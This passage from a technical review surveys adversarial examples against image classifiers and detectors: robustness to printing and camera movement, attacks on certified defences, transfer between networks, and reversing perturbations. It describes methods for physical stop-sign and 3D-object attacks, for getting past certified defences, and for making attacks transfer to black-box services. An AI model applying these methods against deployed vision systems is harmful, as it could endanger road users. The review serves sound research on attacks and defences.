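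How fragile an adversarial image is probably also depends on the kind of disturbance. Weak noise leaves the first perturbation in the image, but blurring can partly remove it, as Zuo and Zeng's erasing and inpainting seemed to do, however deep the image was in the wrong class. In digital tests on 1,000 images with a perturbation budget of 16/255, Kurakin and colleagues found that changes in brightness and contrast restored the correct label for fewer than 5% of FGSM and BIM images. Blur, JPEG compression and noise could restore it for 80% to 90% of the images from iterative attacks.

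### The dispute over a moving camera

Kurakin and colleagues had pointed the camera roughly straight at the page. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, objected that a camera on a car films a sign from changing distances and angles. They attacked pictures of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Their main target was YOLO, an object detector, which locates the objects in a scene as well as labelling them.

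The destruction rate for an iterative attack rose from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres. For L-BFGS, an early attack that keeps the perturbation small, it rose from 51% to 93%. The rates at 1.5 metres are based on few signs, because YOLO found only 28 of the 100 unperturbed prints at that distance. Against a traffic-sign classifier, the destruction rate for FGSM fell with distance, from 70% to 22%, probably because its perturbation was coarser and more visible from farther away.

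Lu and colleagues also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misread the perturbed signs. It mistook one for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. They argued that a car taking a majority vote over recent frames would still stop. But they hadn't designed the signs to work across changes in distance or angle, so their results show that ordinary attacks don't happen to keep working as the camera moves. They left open whether someone could design an attack that does.

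Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered with a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). An ordinary targeted attack raises the probability of the chosen wrong class for one image. EOT raises its average over a whole distribution T of transformations, such as rotations, changes of scale and changes of lighting. It looks for the image x′ that maximises

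E over t ∼ T of [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

where y is the chosen wrong class and P is the probability that the classifier gives it. The second term penalises visible change. It compares the transformed images in LAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see, and λ sets its weight. At each step the attack draws random transformations, computes the gradient through them and averages the results.

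For a solid object, the transformation renders its coloured surface as a picture from some angle. Once the pose is fixed, every pixel is a weighted sum of colours on the surface plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. Athalye and colleagues also included camera noise, lighting and the printer's colour errors before they had two objects 3D-printed. They wanted the classifier to label a turtle as a rifle and a baseball as an espresso, with both target labels chosen at random. They photographed each object 100 times from different viewpoints.

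| Test | Chosen wrong label | Other wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, simulated changes | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 200 textured objects, simulated views | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle, photographs | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Printed baseball, photographs | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier had recognised the unperturbed prints in every photograph. When it did not give a perturbed print the attacker's chosen label, it often gave a related one, such as "revolver" for the turtle or "coffee" for the baseball. EOT guarantees nothing outside the distribution of transformations the attacker chose, and no image could remain adversarial after a transformation that replaced every pixel with a random value. But the experiment answers the question Lu and colleagues had raised, at least for classifiers.

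Attacks that fooled object detectors came a little later. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) argued that a classifier receives a cropped sign, while a detector must first estimate where the sign is, which it does imprecisely. A stop sign that Evtimov and colleagues had designed to work from changing viewpoints fooled neither YOLO nor Faster R-CNN. Later that year, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, built patterns that fooled both detectors, including on physical objects, though the perturbations had to be large. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) described posters and stickers that made a detector miss a stop sign at varying distances and angles.

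An attacker can plan for compression in the same way. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) notes that JPEG compression often removes small perturbations, even at a fairly high quality of 75. But the perturbation can persist if the attacker computes the gradient through both the compression and the model. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) applies this idea to stop people from using photographs to train deepfake generators. Its perturbations are in the coarser patterns that JPEG keeps, and their structure was still visible after compression at qualities 75 and 50. This is evidence that the perturbations survive compression, though the target is an image generator, not a classifier.

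Compression was also a limited defence in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026), which reports attacks on three programs that try to tell generated images from real ones. Light JPEG compression, at quality 90, slightly improved their performance under attack, but stronger compression did more harm than good. The programs generally still misclassified the perturbed fakes.

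Compressing natural images can even make them easier to attack. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026), FGSM reduced a network's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, to 23.4% without compression and to 8.5% when the images were first compressed with JPEG. Survival tests use the opposite order, compressing images after the attack.

### Setting the depth in advance

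EOT makes an image secure against particular changes. The confidence parameter κ in the C&W attack is a more general control. Carlini and Wagner define the penalty for a chosen class t as

f(x′) = max{ maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ }

where Zᵢ is the logit of class i. The penalty keeps falling as class t's lead grows, until the outer maximum stops the fall at −κ. Beyond that point only the distance term changes, so the image settles where class t leads by κ, and not on the boundary as in the κ = 0 case that Rottmann and colleagues analysed.

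In the straight-boundary example, the attack's output would lie κ/2 past the boundary. More generally, if the lead over each rival class can shrink by at most L per unit of distance, no perturbation shorter than κ/L can change the label.

A real network's slope varies, so κ sets the lead exactly but the depth only approximately. The approximation may be fairly good along the path of the attack. On 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that the chosen class's logit changed almost linearly between the natural image and the adversarial one, with a correlation above 0.9. This result doesn't show how quickly the lead shrinks in other directions, which a second attack could take.

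Raising κ slowed Zhao and colleagues' second attack, and it can defeat some other defences that depend on a nearby boundary. *Defending against Adversarial Attack towards Deep Neural Networks via Collaborative Multi-task Training* (2018) describes a defence that adjusts the decision boundaries so that adversarial images close to them no longer work. Images made with a high κ still worked because they usually lie far from the boundary, so the defence needs a separate detector for them.

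Raising κ has drawbacks for the attacker. *TREND* (2020) reports that it made C&W images more likely to fool other networks but required larger perturbations. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 ImageNet classifiers, a higher κ improved transfer only slightly and made the attack fail more often.

### Wrong labels with certificates of robustness

Some classifiers output a certificate with their label, which is a mathematical guarantee that no image within a distance r of the input would get a different label. The input's margin is therefore at least r. If adversarial images were fragile by nature, their certified r should rarely be large.

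In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) made adversarial images with large certified radii. They mainly attacked randomized smoothing, a method that adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common label. The more the copies agree, the larger the certified radius r. An ordinary adversarial image close to a boundary would split the vote and get a small radius or no label.

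Their Shadow Attack looks for a perturbation that gives nearly all of the noisy copies the same wrong label. It averages the loss over 400 such copies, much as EOT averages over viewpoints. It puts no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. Instead it maximises

L(x + δ) − λ_c · C(δ) − λ_tv · TV(δ) − λ_s · Dissim(δ)

where L rewards agreement on the wrong label. C penalises a shift in the average of each colour channel, TV penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and Dissim penalises changing red, green and blue by different amounts. The result is a smooth lightening and darkening that resembles a shadow. It can be large in the L2 norm and still look natural.

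The table compares the average certified radii of natural and attacked images. The noise level is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise.

| Dataset | Noise level | Natural images | Shadow Attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
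| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the mislabelled images had larger guaranteed margins than natural images at every noise level. On ImageNet, their margins matched those of natural images at the lowest noise level and were much smaller at the other two. Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of ImageNet's wrong classes for each image to save computation, so trying more might have produced larger margins.

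CROWN-IBP, a method that certifies robustness in the L-infinity norm, gave a similar result. At a radius of 8/255, nine small CIFAR-10 networks gave a certified wrong label to about 33% of attacked images on average, but a certified correct label to only about 28% of natural images. When the researchers optimised the attack only for a wrong label and not for a certificate, it failed to get a certified wrong label about 50% more often. How secure the image was again depended on what the attacker had optimised for.

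None of these certificates is false. A certificate with radius r guarantees that the label stays the same within r, so anyone who made the image from one with a different label must have changed it by more than r. It doesn't guarantee that the label is correct or that nobody changed the image by a larger amount. Certification therefore can't by itself separate clean images from adversarial ones, as *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) also points out. The paper adds that certificates can help an attacker. An attack that used them found smaller perturbations than comparable attacks 74% more often.

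### The price of a secure wrong label

The definition of the margin implies that a secure adversarial image needs a larger perturbation. The natural image has a different label and lies at a distance ‖δ‖ from the adversarial one, so the adversarial image's margin cannot exceed ‖δ‖. If the boundary is flat, the perturbation must be even larger, at least twice the image's original margin, to make the image as secure in the wrong class as it was in the right one. The image has to move at least its original margin to reach the boundary, and then the same distance again beyond it.

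Athalye and colleagues found that the perturbation needed also grows with the range of changes the image has to survive. Resisting rotation alone took a smaller perturbation than resisting rotation, shifting and rescaling together. By their measure, the average change per pixel was about a hundred times larger for the simulated objects than for the flat images. Some of their perturbations were imperceptible and others were noticeable, although people could still recognise the object.

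Perturbations that fool detectors in the street are usually easy to see. *ShapeShifter* (2018), which presents an attack on Faster R-CNN, describes its perturbations as overt and states that a person would probably notice them. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, gives two reasons: the camera has to be able to capture the perturbation from a distance, and a traffic sign is so plain that any addition stands out. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions whether such attacks are worth the trouble, since an attacker could put a bag over the stop sign or knock it down.

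An attacker can often move a digital image well past the decision boundary with a small change, because natural images lie close to the boundary in ordinary networks. Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack on CIFAR-10 needed an average change of only 0.0092 per value, or a little over 2/255, to reach the easiest wrong class. The usual limit is 8/255, so on a network like theirs, an attacker can cross the boundary and still use most of the allowed change to move deeper into the wrong class.

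## The view that adversarial perturbations are patterns shared between models

Printing, noise and second attacks change an adversarial image, but researchers can also keep the image and change the classifier. The image should fool other networks trained for the same task if its perturbation is a pattern that many networks associate with the wrong class, but they should label it correctly if the error depends on a peculiarity of the first network. Transfer between networks is therefore the main evidence for the view that perturbations are shared patterns.

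### The first reports of transfer

Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that adversarial images transfer between networks. They made adversarial images of MNIST digits for one network and tested them on others, some with a different design and some trained on a separate part of the data. Rozsa, Günther and Boult recount in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) that a relatively large fraction of the images fooled the other networks. The separate training data matters because networks with no training images in common can't share a mistake by memorising the same pictures.

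Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that adversarial perturbations transfer between models because they line up closely with the models' weights. If two classifiers learn similar weights for the same task, a perturbation that lowers one classifier's score also lowers the other's.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that this explanation doesn't carry over to large ImageNet networks. For most images, the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles. A small step along one network's gradient should therefore barely change another's scores, but adversarial images still transferred between these networks.

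### Why a wrong label transfers more easily than a chosen one

Liu and colleagues used five networks and 100 images that all five labelled correctly. They attacked one network at a time and tested the results on the other four. For targeted attacks, they picked a wrong label far in meaning from the right one. They then attacked four networks together and tested the images on the fifth. The joint targeted attack minimises

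−log( Σᵢ αᵢ · Jᵢ(x′) ) + λ · d(x, x′)

where Jᵢ is the probability that network i gives the chosen class, the weights αᵢ add up to one, and d is the size of the perturbation. Liu and colleagues set λ to zero and controlled the size through the length of the steps. The table shows how often the images fooled a network that the attack had not used. For targeted attacks, only the chosen label counts as a success. The ranges cover the four networks that could serve as the source.

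| Network tested | Untargeted, one source | Untargeted, four sources | Targeted, one source | Targeted, four sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 61–81% | 100% | 1–4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 62–87% | 99% | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 66–83% | 98% | 0–3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 79–81% | 94% | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 82–95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |

These networks are about ten years old, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest. The perturbations were also large. With one source network, the root-mean-square change was about 23 of the 255 intensity steps, far above the usual limit of 8. When Liu and colleagues kept the change below 2 steps, the images still fooled the network they had attacked but transferred poorly to other networks.

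Liu and colleagues studied why targeted and untargeted attacks differ so much by mapping how five networks labeled altered versions of a photograph of an anemone fish. These versions lay on a plane, with one axis following VGG-16's gradient and the other a random direction. The regions where the networks gave the correct label had almost the same outline. An untargeted attack only has to move an image out of the correct region, so one that succeeds against one network usually succeeds against the others.

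For a targeted attack to transfer, both networks must also assign the chosen label to the same region of input space. Along VGG-16's gradient, the three ResNets all gave "orange" as their first wrong label, but farther out the networks disagreed. No network used more than 21 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels anywhere on the plane, so an attack confined to it could not reach most target labels. When Liu and colleagues plotted a different plane, through an image made to fool four of the networks, the target regions of those four lined up well. The fifth network also had a target region there, but it was much smaller.

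This map covers only one photograph, and it gives the view only partial support. The networks' boundaries around the correct class were more alike than the wrong classes they assigned beyond those boundaries. If a perturbation were a pattern that every network assigned to the same wrong class, attacks built on a single network should have transferred their chosen label more often. But the joint attack shows that some patterns do transfer a chosen label across networks, and that an attacker can find them by searching for patterns that work on several networks at once.

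Some of these patterns worked on Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model and training data Liu and colleagues didn't know. Its list of labels differed from ImageNet's, so they judged by eye whether its labels were wrong. Clarifai mislabeled 57% of the targeted images made from VGG-16 and gave 2% a label close to the chosen one. For images made from four networks together, the figures were 76% and 18%.

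### Transfer and the size of the perturbation

Transfer rates drop sharply when an attack stops as soon as it succeeds. For 10,000 ImageNet pictures and eight networks, Rozsa and colleagues made the smallest perturbation along a given direction that would change the label. With the gradient-sign direction that FGSM uses, 29% of the images made for VGG-16 also fooled VGG-19, a closely related network. The rate was 12.13% from ResNet-101 to ResNet-50 and 7.97% the other way. When they followed the raw gradient instead, or raised the score of one rival class, the rate never exceeded 10% between any two different networks.

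Rozsa and colleagues think the sign version transferred better because it changes every pixel by the same amount, including pixels that hardly matter to the network under attack but may matter to another network. When Liu and colleagues compared perturbations of the same overall size, however, the raw gradient transferred better than its sign. The two results are compatible because Rozsa and colleagues let each attack stop at its own minimum size.

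The distances between models' decision boundaries help to explain why the size of a perturbation matters. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network on MNIST. From each test image they moved in a straight line until the predicted label changed, and compared where this happened across models. They moved towards an adversarial image, towards the nearest test image of another class, and towards a random input.

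For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to either. In the adversarial direction, one undefended neural network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image in the L2 norm, and another's differed from it by 0.32. By these averages, a perturbation about a fifth longer than the minimum would cross both. DeepFool goes only 2% past the first boundary, which would often be too little to cross the second, but Tramèr and colleagues used perturbations of length 5, which was more than enough. When they adversarially trained the second network, the gap rose to 0.63, still far too small to stop perturbations of that length.

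The models' decision boundaries were also close together in directions unrelated to any attack. This weakens the case for special adversarial patterns, because two models with similar boundaries everywhere will share adversarial images even without such patterns. On this explanation, a perturbation transfers when it pushes an image far enough past the first model's boundary to cross the second's as well, and fails to transfer when it stops just past the first.

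### Counting the directions that two models share

An image usually has many adversarial directions, not just one. Tramèr and colleagues estimated how many by looking for perturbations at right angles to each other that all fool the same network. Suppose the gradient of the loss is g, the perturbation has length ε, and the loss must rise by γ before the label changes. A perturbation that follows g exactly raises the loss by about ε‖g‖. One at an angle raises it by less, and still succeeds if the cosine of the angle is at least

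α = γ / (ε‖g‖)

When directions are at right angles to each other, the squared cosines of their angles with g add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α² of them can have a cosine of α or more. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a set of this size, rounded down to a whole number, exists if the space has enough dimensions.

In the straight-boundary example, the margin is 1.5 and the fixed-budget attack has a budget of 4. A successful perturbation needs a cosine of at least 1.5/4, or 0.375, which allows seven directions. Doubling the budget to 8 allows 28. The number of directions grows with the square of the ratio of budget to margin, so it is not a fixed property of a network.

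Tramèr and colleagues tested two fully connected MNIST networks with perturbations of length up to 5. They found an average of 44 directions that fooled the first network, 25 of which also fooled the second. The 25 shared dimensions are a small part of the 784 in an MNIST image, but they form a much larger region than a few isolated pockets. Random perturbations of length 5 within the space that these directions span fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%.

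The overlap was much smaller between two convolutional networks, the type of network then standard for images. Tramèr and colleagues found 15 directions for the first network, and only about two of them transferred to the second. Having many adversarial directions also helps explain Liu and colleagues' finding about gradients, because two networks can have steepest directions that are almost perpendicular and still share other directions in which both eventually give a wrong label.

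### A perturbation made without a model

The case for shared patterns is stronger when the perturbation comes from the data rather than from any network. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the MNIST images of 3s and of 7s, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. They then moved every 3 a distance of 4 in this direction towards the 7s, and every 7 the same distance towards the 3s. Some images showed a faint trace of the other digit, but people could still recognise the original digit.

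| Model | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

These perturbations were made without using any model, so they can't depend on one model's peculiarities. The difference between the averages separates the digits, so every model had learned to use it. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, this kind of shift must fool any accurate model of a given type on some images. The quadratic models met those conditions here, but the convolutional network, which resisted the shift best, did not.

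The same researchers then built a dataset on which transfer fails. They altered two central pixels of each digit so that their values had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model can't use this clue, because neither pixel's value alone indicates the digit. A quadratic model can multiply the two values and identify the digit from the sign of the product. Before the change, adversarial images transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, small perturbations still fooled each model, but those that fooled one didn't fool the other.

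The dataset is artificial, but it shows that two accurate models can both be easy to attack without sharing weaknesses. Models share weaknesses when they rely on the same clues. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. Linear classifiers trained on similar data have a common adversarial direction, but not every adversarial direction transfers, and attacks seem more likely to transfer to a model with a simpler decision boundary.

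### A network that learns from mislabelled adversarial images

The best-known argument for the view comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They asked whether a perturbation contains anything that could teach a new network about natural images. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, describes the experiment in the course of replicating it. It has three steps:

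1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Perturb every training image until this classifier gives it the next label in the list of ten, and relabel the image accordingly. For example, a picture of a bird gets a perturbation towards "cat" and the label "cat", although people still see a bird.
3. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on natural images with their true labels.

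The new network can learn either of two rules from the altered pictures. One is that things that look like birds are labeled "cat". A network that learns this rule will call natural birds cats and get nearly every test image wrong. The other is that the pattern in the perturbation means "cat". This rule helps on the test only if natural pictures of cats contain the same pattern.

With perturbations of L2 size 0.5, the new network labelled 43.7% of natural test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. None of its training images had visible content that matched the assigned label. Ilyas and colleagues inferred that the perturbations contained what they call non-robust features, patterns that help predict a natural image's label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Networks trained on similar data would be likely to learn the same features, which would explain why adversarial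 images transfer between them. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, gives the same explanation.

If this view is right, an adversarial image contains real evidence for the wrong class, of a kind that people don't notice, and is not just a natural image that has crossed a badly placed boundary.

### Adversarial images with nothing to teach

Nakkiran showed that other adversarial images contain no such evidence. His attack tries to fool one network while leaving others unaffected. At each step it lowers

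L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

where L is the loss, f is the network under attack, t is the chosen wrong class and y is the true one. The networks fᵢ are ten others with the same design, each trained from a fresh random start. The first term pushes f towards the wrong label, and the second keeps the ten others on the right one.

He tested the images on another network that the attack had not used. He also repeated Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, once with ordinary PGD images and once with his own. In the table, "shifted labels" means the label after the correct one in the list, which a network would give if it had learned to call birds "cat".

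| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Same wrong label from a new network | Network trained on the images: true labels | Network trained on the images: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

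His images almost always fooled the network they were made for and hardly ever fooled another. A network trained on them learned only the rule about visible content, so it scored below chance on the true labels. The ten networks in the attack evidently represented networks outside it well, which suggests that the patterns separately trained networks share are fairly stable.

New networks assigned the attacker's chosen label to Nakkiran's PGD images far more often than to the images Liu and colleagues made using a single network. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Nakkiran's networks all had the same design and chose between ten classes, while Liu and colleagues mostly tested transfer between different designs, with a thousand classes.

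Nakkiran suspected that PGD picks up shared patterns almost by accident. An attack that pushes a picture of a dog towards "plane" might make it bluer, since planes often appear against the sky. He also built a classification problem with no such patterns. Each image was all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and he gave a tenth of them the wrong label. A simple linear classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. But when he trained a large network until it fitted even the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to change its answer on almost every test image. The network was robust when he stopped training after a single pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from overfitting rather than from the images.

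In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They claimed only that some do, so adversarial examples won't disappear as people fix faults in their models. They also took Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, because models failed to learn useful features from the images that didn't transfer. When they added his images to their plot of these two properties, the point fell on the existing trend line.

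They were less convinced that PGD leaks a little of the target class into the image. If the leak were small, they argued, a new network should rely mainly on the visible content, yet their networks did better on the true labels than on the shifted ones. Nakkiran's replication found the same result for the L2 attack (33.2% on true labels, 27.3% on shifted labels) but the opposite for the L∞ attack (23.7% and 40.4%). How much a network learns from the perturbation rather than the visible content seems to depend on the attack.

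Nakkiran also objects to Ilyas and colleagues' formal definition of a non-robust feature, because he thinks every dataset has features that meet it. The objection doesn't affect the experimental results, but it does mean the term explains less than it seems to.

On balance, shared patterns explain many of the images that ordinary attacks produce, but an image can be adversarial without them. Nakkiran had to add a term to his attack to avoid these patterns, so PGD apparently finds them by default. With that term, his attack stayed within the usual limit on perturbation size and fooled the original network almost as often. An attacker can therefore choose whether an adversarial image contains shared patterns, just as they can choose how far past the decision boundary it lies.

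### Perturbing an adversarial image to help it transfer

A second perturbation can also strengthen the first. Huang, Katsman and colleagues, in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019), start with an adversarial image that fools one network and adjust it to fool others. Their method uses the output of a layer partway through the network, before it settles on a label:

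1. Attack the network in the ordinary way to get an adversarial image x′.
2. Choose a layer, with output F, and record how the perturbation changed it: Δ′ = F(x′) − F(x).
3. Go back to the natural image x and adjust its pixels to get a new image x″. The aim is to make the dot product of Δ″ = F(x″) − F(x) with Δ′ as large as possible.
4. After every adjustment, bring the pixel changes back inside the budget.

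The dot product rises when Δ″ grows longer or turns towards Δ′. Huang and colleagues reason that the first attack has found roughly the right direction for fooling other networks, though not the best one. A longer perturbation would be easier to see in the image, but the change in the layer's output can grow while the pixels stay within the same limit.

The third step restarts from the natural image and uses the adversarial one only as a guide, so the procedure isn't strictly a second attack. But the final perturbation is still a reworked version of the first, and it keeps what other networks respond to. The table shows the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks on images made to attack ResNet18, so lower figures mean a more successful attack. Momentum BIM is a version of BIM that carries over part of each step into the next. Both versions of each attack ran for a similar number of iterations.

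| Network tested | Momentum BIM alone | Momentum BIM, then adjusted | C&W alone | C&W, then adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (attacked) | 5.7% | 11.3% | 7.3% | 5.2% |
| SENet18 | 33.8% | 30.6% | 85.4% | 41.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 35.1% | 30.4% | 84.4% | 41.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 45.1% | 37.7% | 90.6% | 57.3% |

C&W images hardly transferred before the adjustment, which fits the earlier results on small perturbations. Afterwards they fooled the other networks about half the time. The original C&W perturbation therefore already pointed in a direction that affects other networks, but was too small. Transfer improved less for momentum BIM images, which also became slightly less effective against ResNet18 itself.

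The best results came from an intermediate layer. Huang and colleagues compared the first perturbation with one that fooled all four networks at once, and found that the two pointed in more similar directions in later layers, which favours a late layer. However, the last few layers are nearly linear and follow the attacked network's own boundary too closely. Results improved further, especially in early layers, when the researchers used the image that fooled all four networks as the guide.

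### The influence of the original image

Adversarial images made from some photographs transfer between models far better than those made from others. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) took 19,025 ImageNet photographs that seven networks all labelled correctly, and added ordinary noise or changed the contrast, without any attack. About half of the photographs changed label for at least one network, and the researchers called these fragile.

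Adversarial images made from fragile photographs transferred much more often. With PGD, 75% of those made for AlexNet also fooled SqueezeNet, compared with 24% for the remaining photographs. Fragile photographs also needed smaller perturbations. Transfer was somewhat predictable from a network's output, since adversarial images tended to transfer better when the original photograph's second-highest score was close to its highest.

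A high transfer rate can therefore occur because the natural images were already close to several networks' boundaries, and be weak evidence about the perturbation. The choice of images also makes small experiments unreliable. Liu and colleagues used 100 photographs, but even when Ozbulak and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 at random, the transfer rate between the same two networks could differ by up to 12.5 percentage points from one draw to another.

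The study also included two vision transformers, a newer design that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. PGD images made for one transformer fooled the other 45% of the time in one direction and 67% in the other. Images made for the five convolutional networks fooled a transformer 2% to 6% of the time, while images made for the transformers fooled the convolutional networks 11% to 41% of the time. If perturbations are shared patterns, many are shared within a family of designs and not by every model trained on the same photographs.

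### Whether the patterns affect people

If some perturbations contain real evidence for the wrong class, they might influence people as well as networks. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested this on 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). The researchers made targeted images against ten convolutional networks at once, blurring the networks' input to mimic how the eye blurs things away from the centre of vision. Each image appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns that cut short further processing. Participants chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

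In some trials neither label was right. A participant might see an aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People picked the attacker's label significantly more often than the other label in all three pairs of classes. If the perturbation had only made the picture harder to see, they should have picked both labels equally often.

In other trials one label was right, and people made more mistakes on adversarial images than on natural ones. The researchers also flipped some perturbations upside down before adding them to the image. A flipped perturbation has the same strength and texture but no longer lines up with the image, and it changed test networks' labels less than 1.5% of the time. People made fewer mistakes with flipped perturbations than with the original ones. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables but less clear for spiders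 and snakes.

This is good evidence that networks and people share some of the patterns, but only under conditions that favour the attacker. The perturbations were visible on the screen, changing pixel values by up to 32 of 255 steps, or 40 in the trials with no right answer, which is four or five times the usual limit. With unlimited time, people generally still recognised the true class. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that the perturbations often blurred or sharpened edges and altered textures, changes that people might respond to for ordinary reasons. We can therefore infer little from the result about perturbations too small to see.

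### Whether images that transfer also resist noise

Adversarial images that transfer well probably resist noise better, at least when the difference comes from how far the attack went. The evidence is mostly indirect. *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, 2018) added slight Gaussian noise to a network's weights instead of to the image. This moves the decision boundary a little without moving the image. Accuracy on natural CIFAR-10 images fell only from 84.0% to 83.3%.

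The network labelled almost none of the C&W images correctly before the researchers added this noise. With the confidence parameter κ at zero, the noise raised accuracy on targeted images by up to 69.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 66.3 on MNIST. At higher values of κ, most of this benefit disappeared, and the images fooled separately trained networks more often. Images farther past the boundary were thus more likely to stay misclassified after either a small shift of the boundary or a complete change of network.

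Comparisons between attacks give similar evidence. Noise had no effect on PGD images in Wu and colleagues' test, and new networks fairly often give PGD images the same wrong label. Images from attacks that seek the smallest perturbation withstand noise poorly and transfer poorly to new networks. However, these comparisons draw on different networks and settings, and the attacks differ in more than depth.

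None of this shows that a shared pattern protects an image from noise. Depth past the decision boundary could explain both transfer and resistance to noise, since an image far past one network's boundary is likely to be past another's and also takes more noise to bring back. Nakkiran's images could help separate the two explanations, because they fool their own network about as reliably as PGD images do but don't transfer. If noise restored the right label to them more often than to PGD images with the same lead in the logits, the shared pattern would have to explain some of the PGD images' resistance to noise.

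## Whether a second perturbation brings back the right label

A second attack can push an adversarial image out of the wrong class without returning it to the right one. Because the defender doesn't know the right label, the second attack has to be untargeted. If a classifier labels a perturbed picture of a bagel "piano", the attack succeeds as soon as any other class gets the highest score, and only one of ImageNet's 999 other classes is correct.

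Which class takes over depends largely on which ones were close behind. A gradient attack raises the loss for the current label t. For a softmax classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient is

∇L = Σᵢ≠ₜ pᵢ · ∇(Zᵢ − Zₜ)

where Zᵢ is the logit of class i and pᵢ is its softmax output. Each term is the direction in which one rival class gains on t fastest, weighted by that rival's current output. If the outputs are 50% piano, 49% bagel and 1% everything else, "bagel" gets 98% of the weight and the image moves almost straight towards it. If the first attack went further and left 90% piano, 8% doughnut and 2% bagel, the image moves mostly towards "doughnut", and the second attack probably replaces one wrong label with another.

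### Reversing a perturbation without knowing it

Morimoto and colleagues argue that lowering the classifier's confidence in the wrong label roughly reverses the first perturbation. They start from an ideal first attack, which finds the smallest perturbation δ\* that changes the label of x. The result lies only just past the boundary, so removing a small fraction μ of the perturbation would restore the original class C(x):

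C(x + (1 − μ)δ\*) = C(x)

The second attack looks for the smallest change that gives x + δ\* a different label, and −μδ\* is approximately that change. The defender can't compute it directly without the original image. But if the model is linear and only two classes matter, the gradient of the loss for the current label supplies the direction:

−δ\* = λ · ∇L(x + δ\*, C(x + δ\*)), with λ > 0

In the straight-boundary example, the first attack lowered the image's score by moving it opposite to the weight vector w. Raising the loss for label B means raising the score again, so the second attack moves the image along w, reversing the first attack's direction. The equation is exact only in the L2 norm. In the L-infinity norm, the shortest perturbation follows the signs of the weights rather than the weights themselves, but following the gradient still moves the image back across the boundary.

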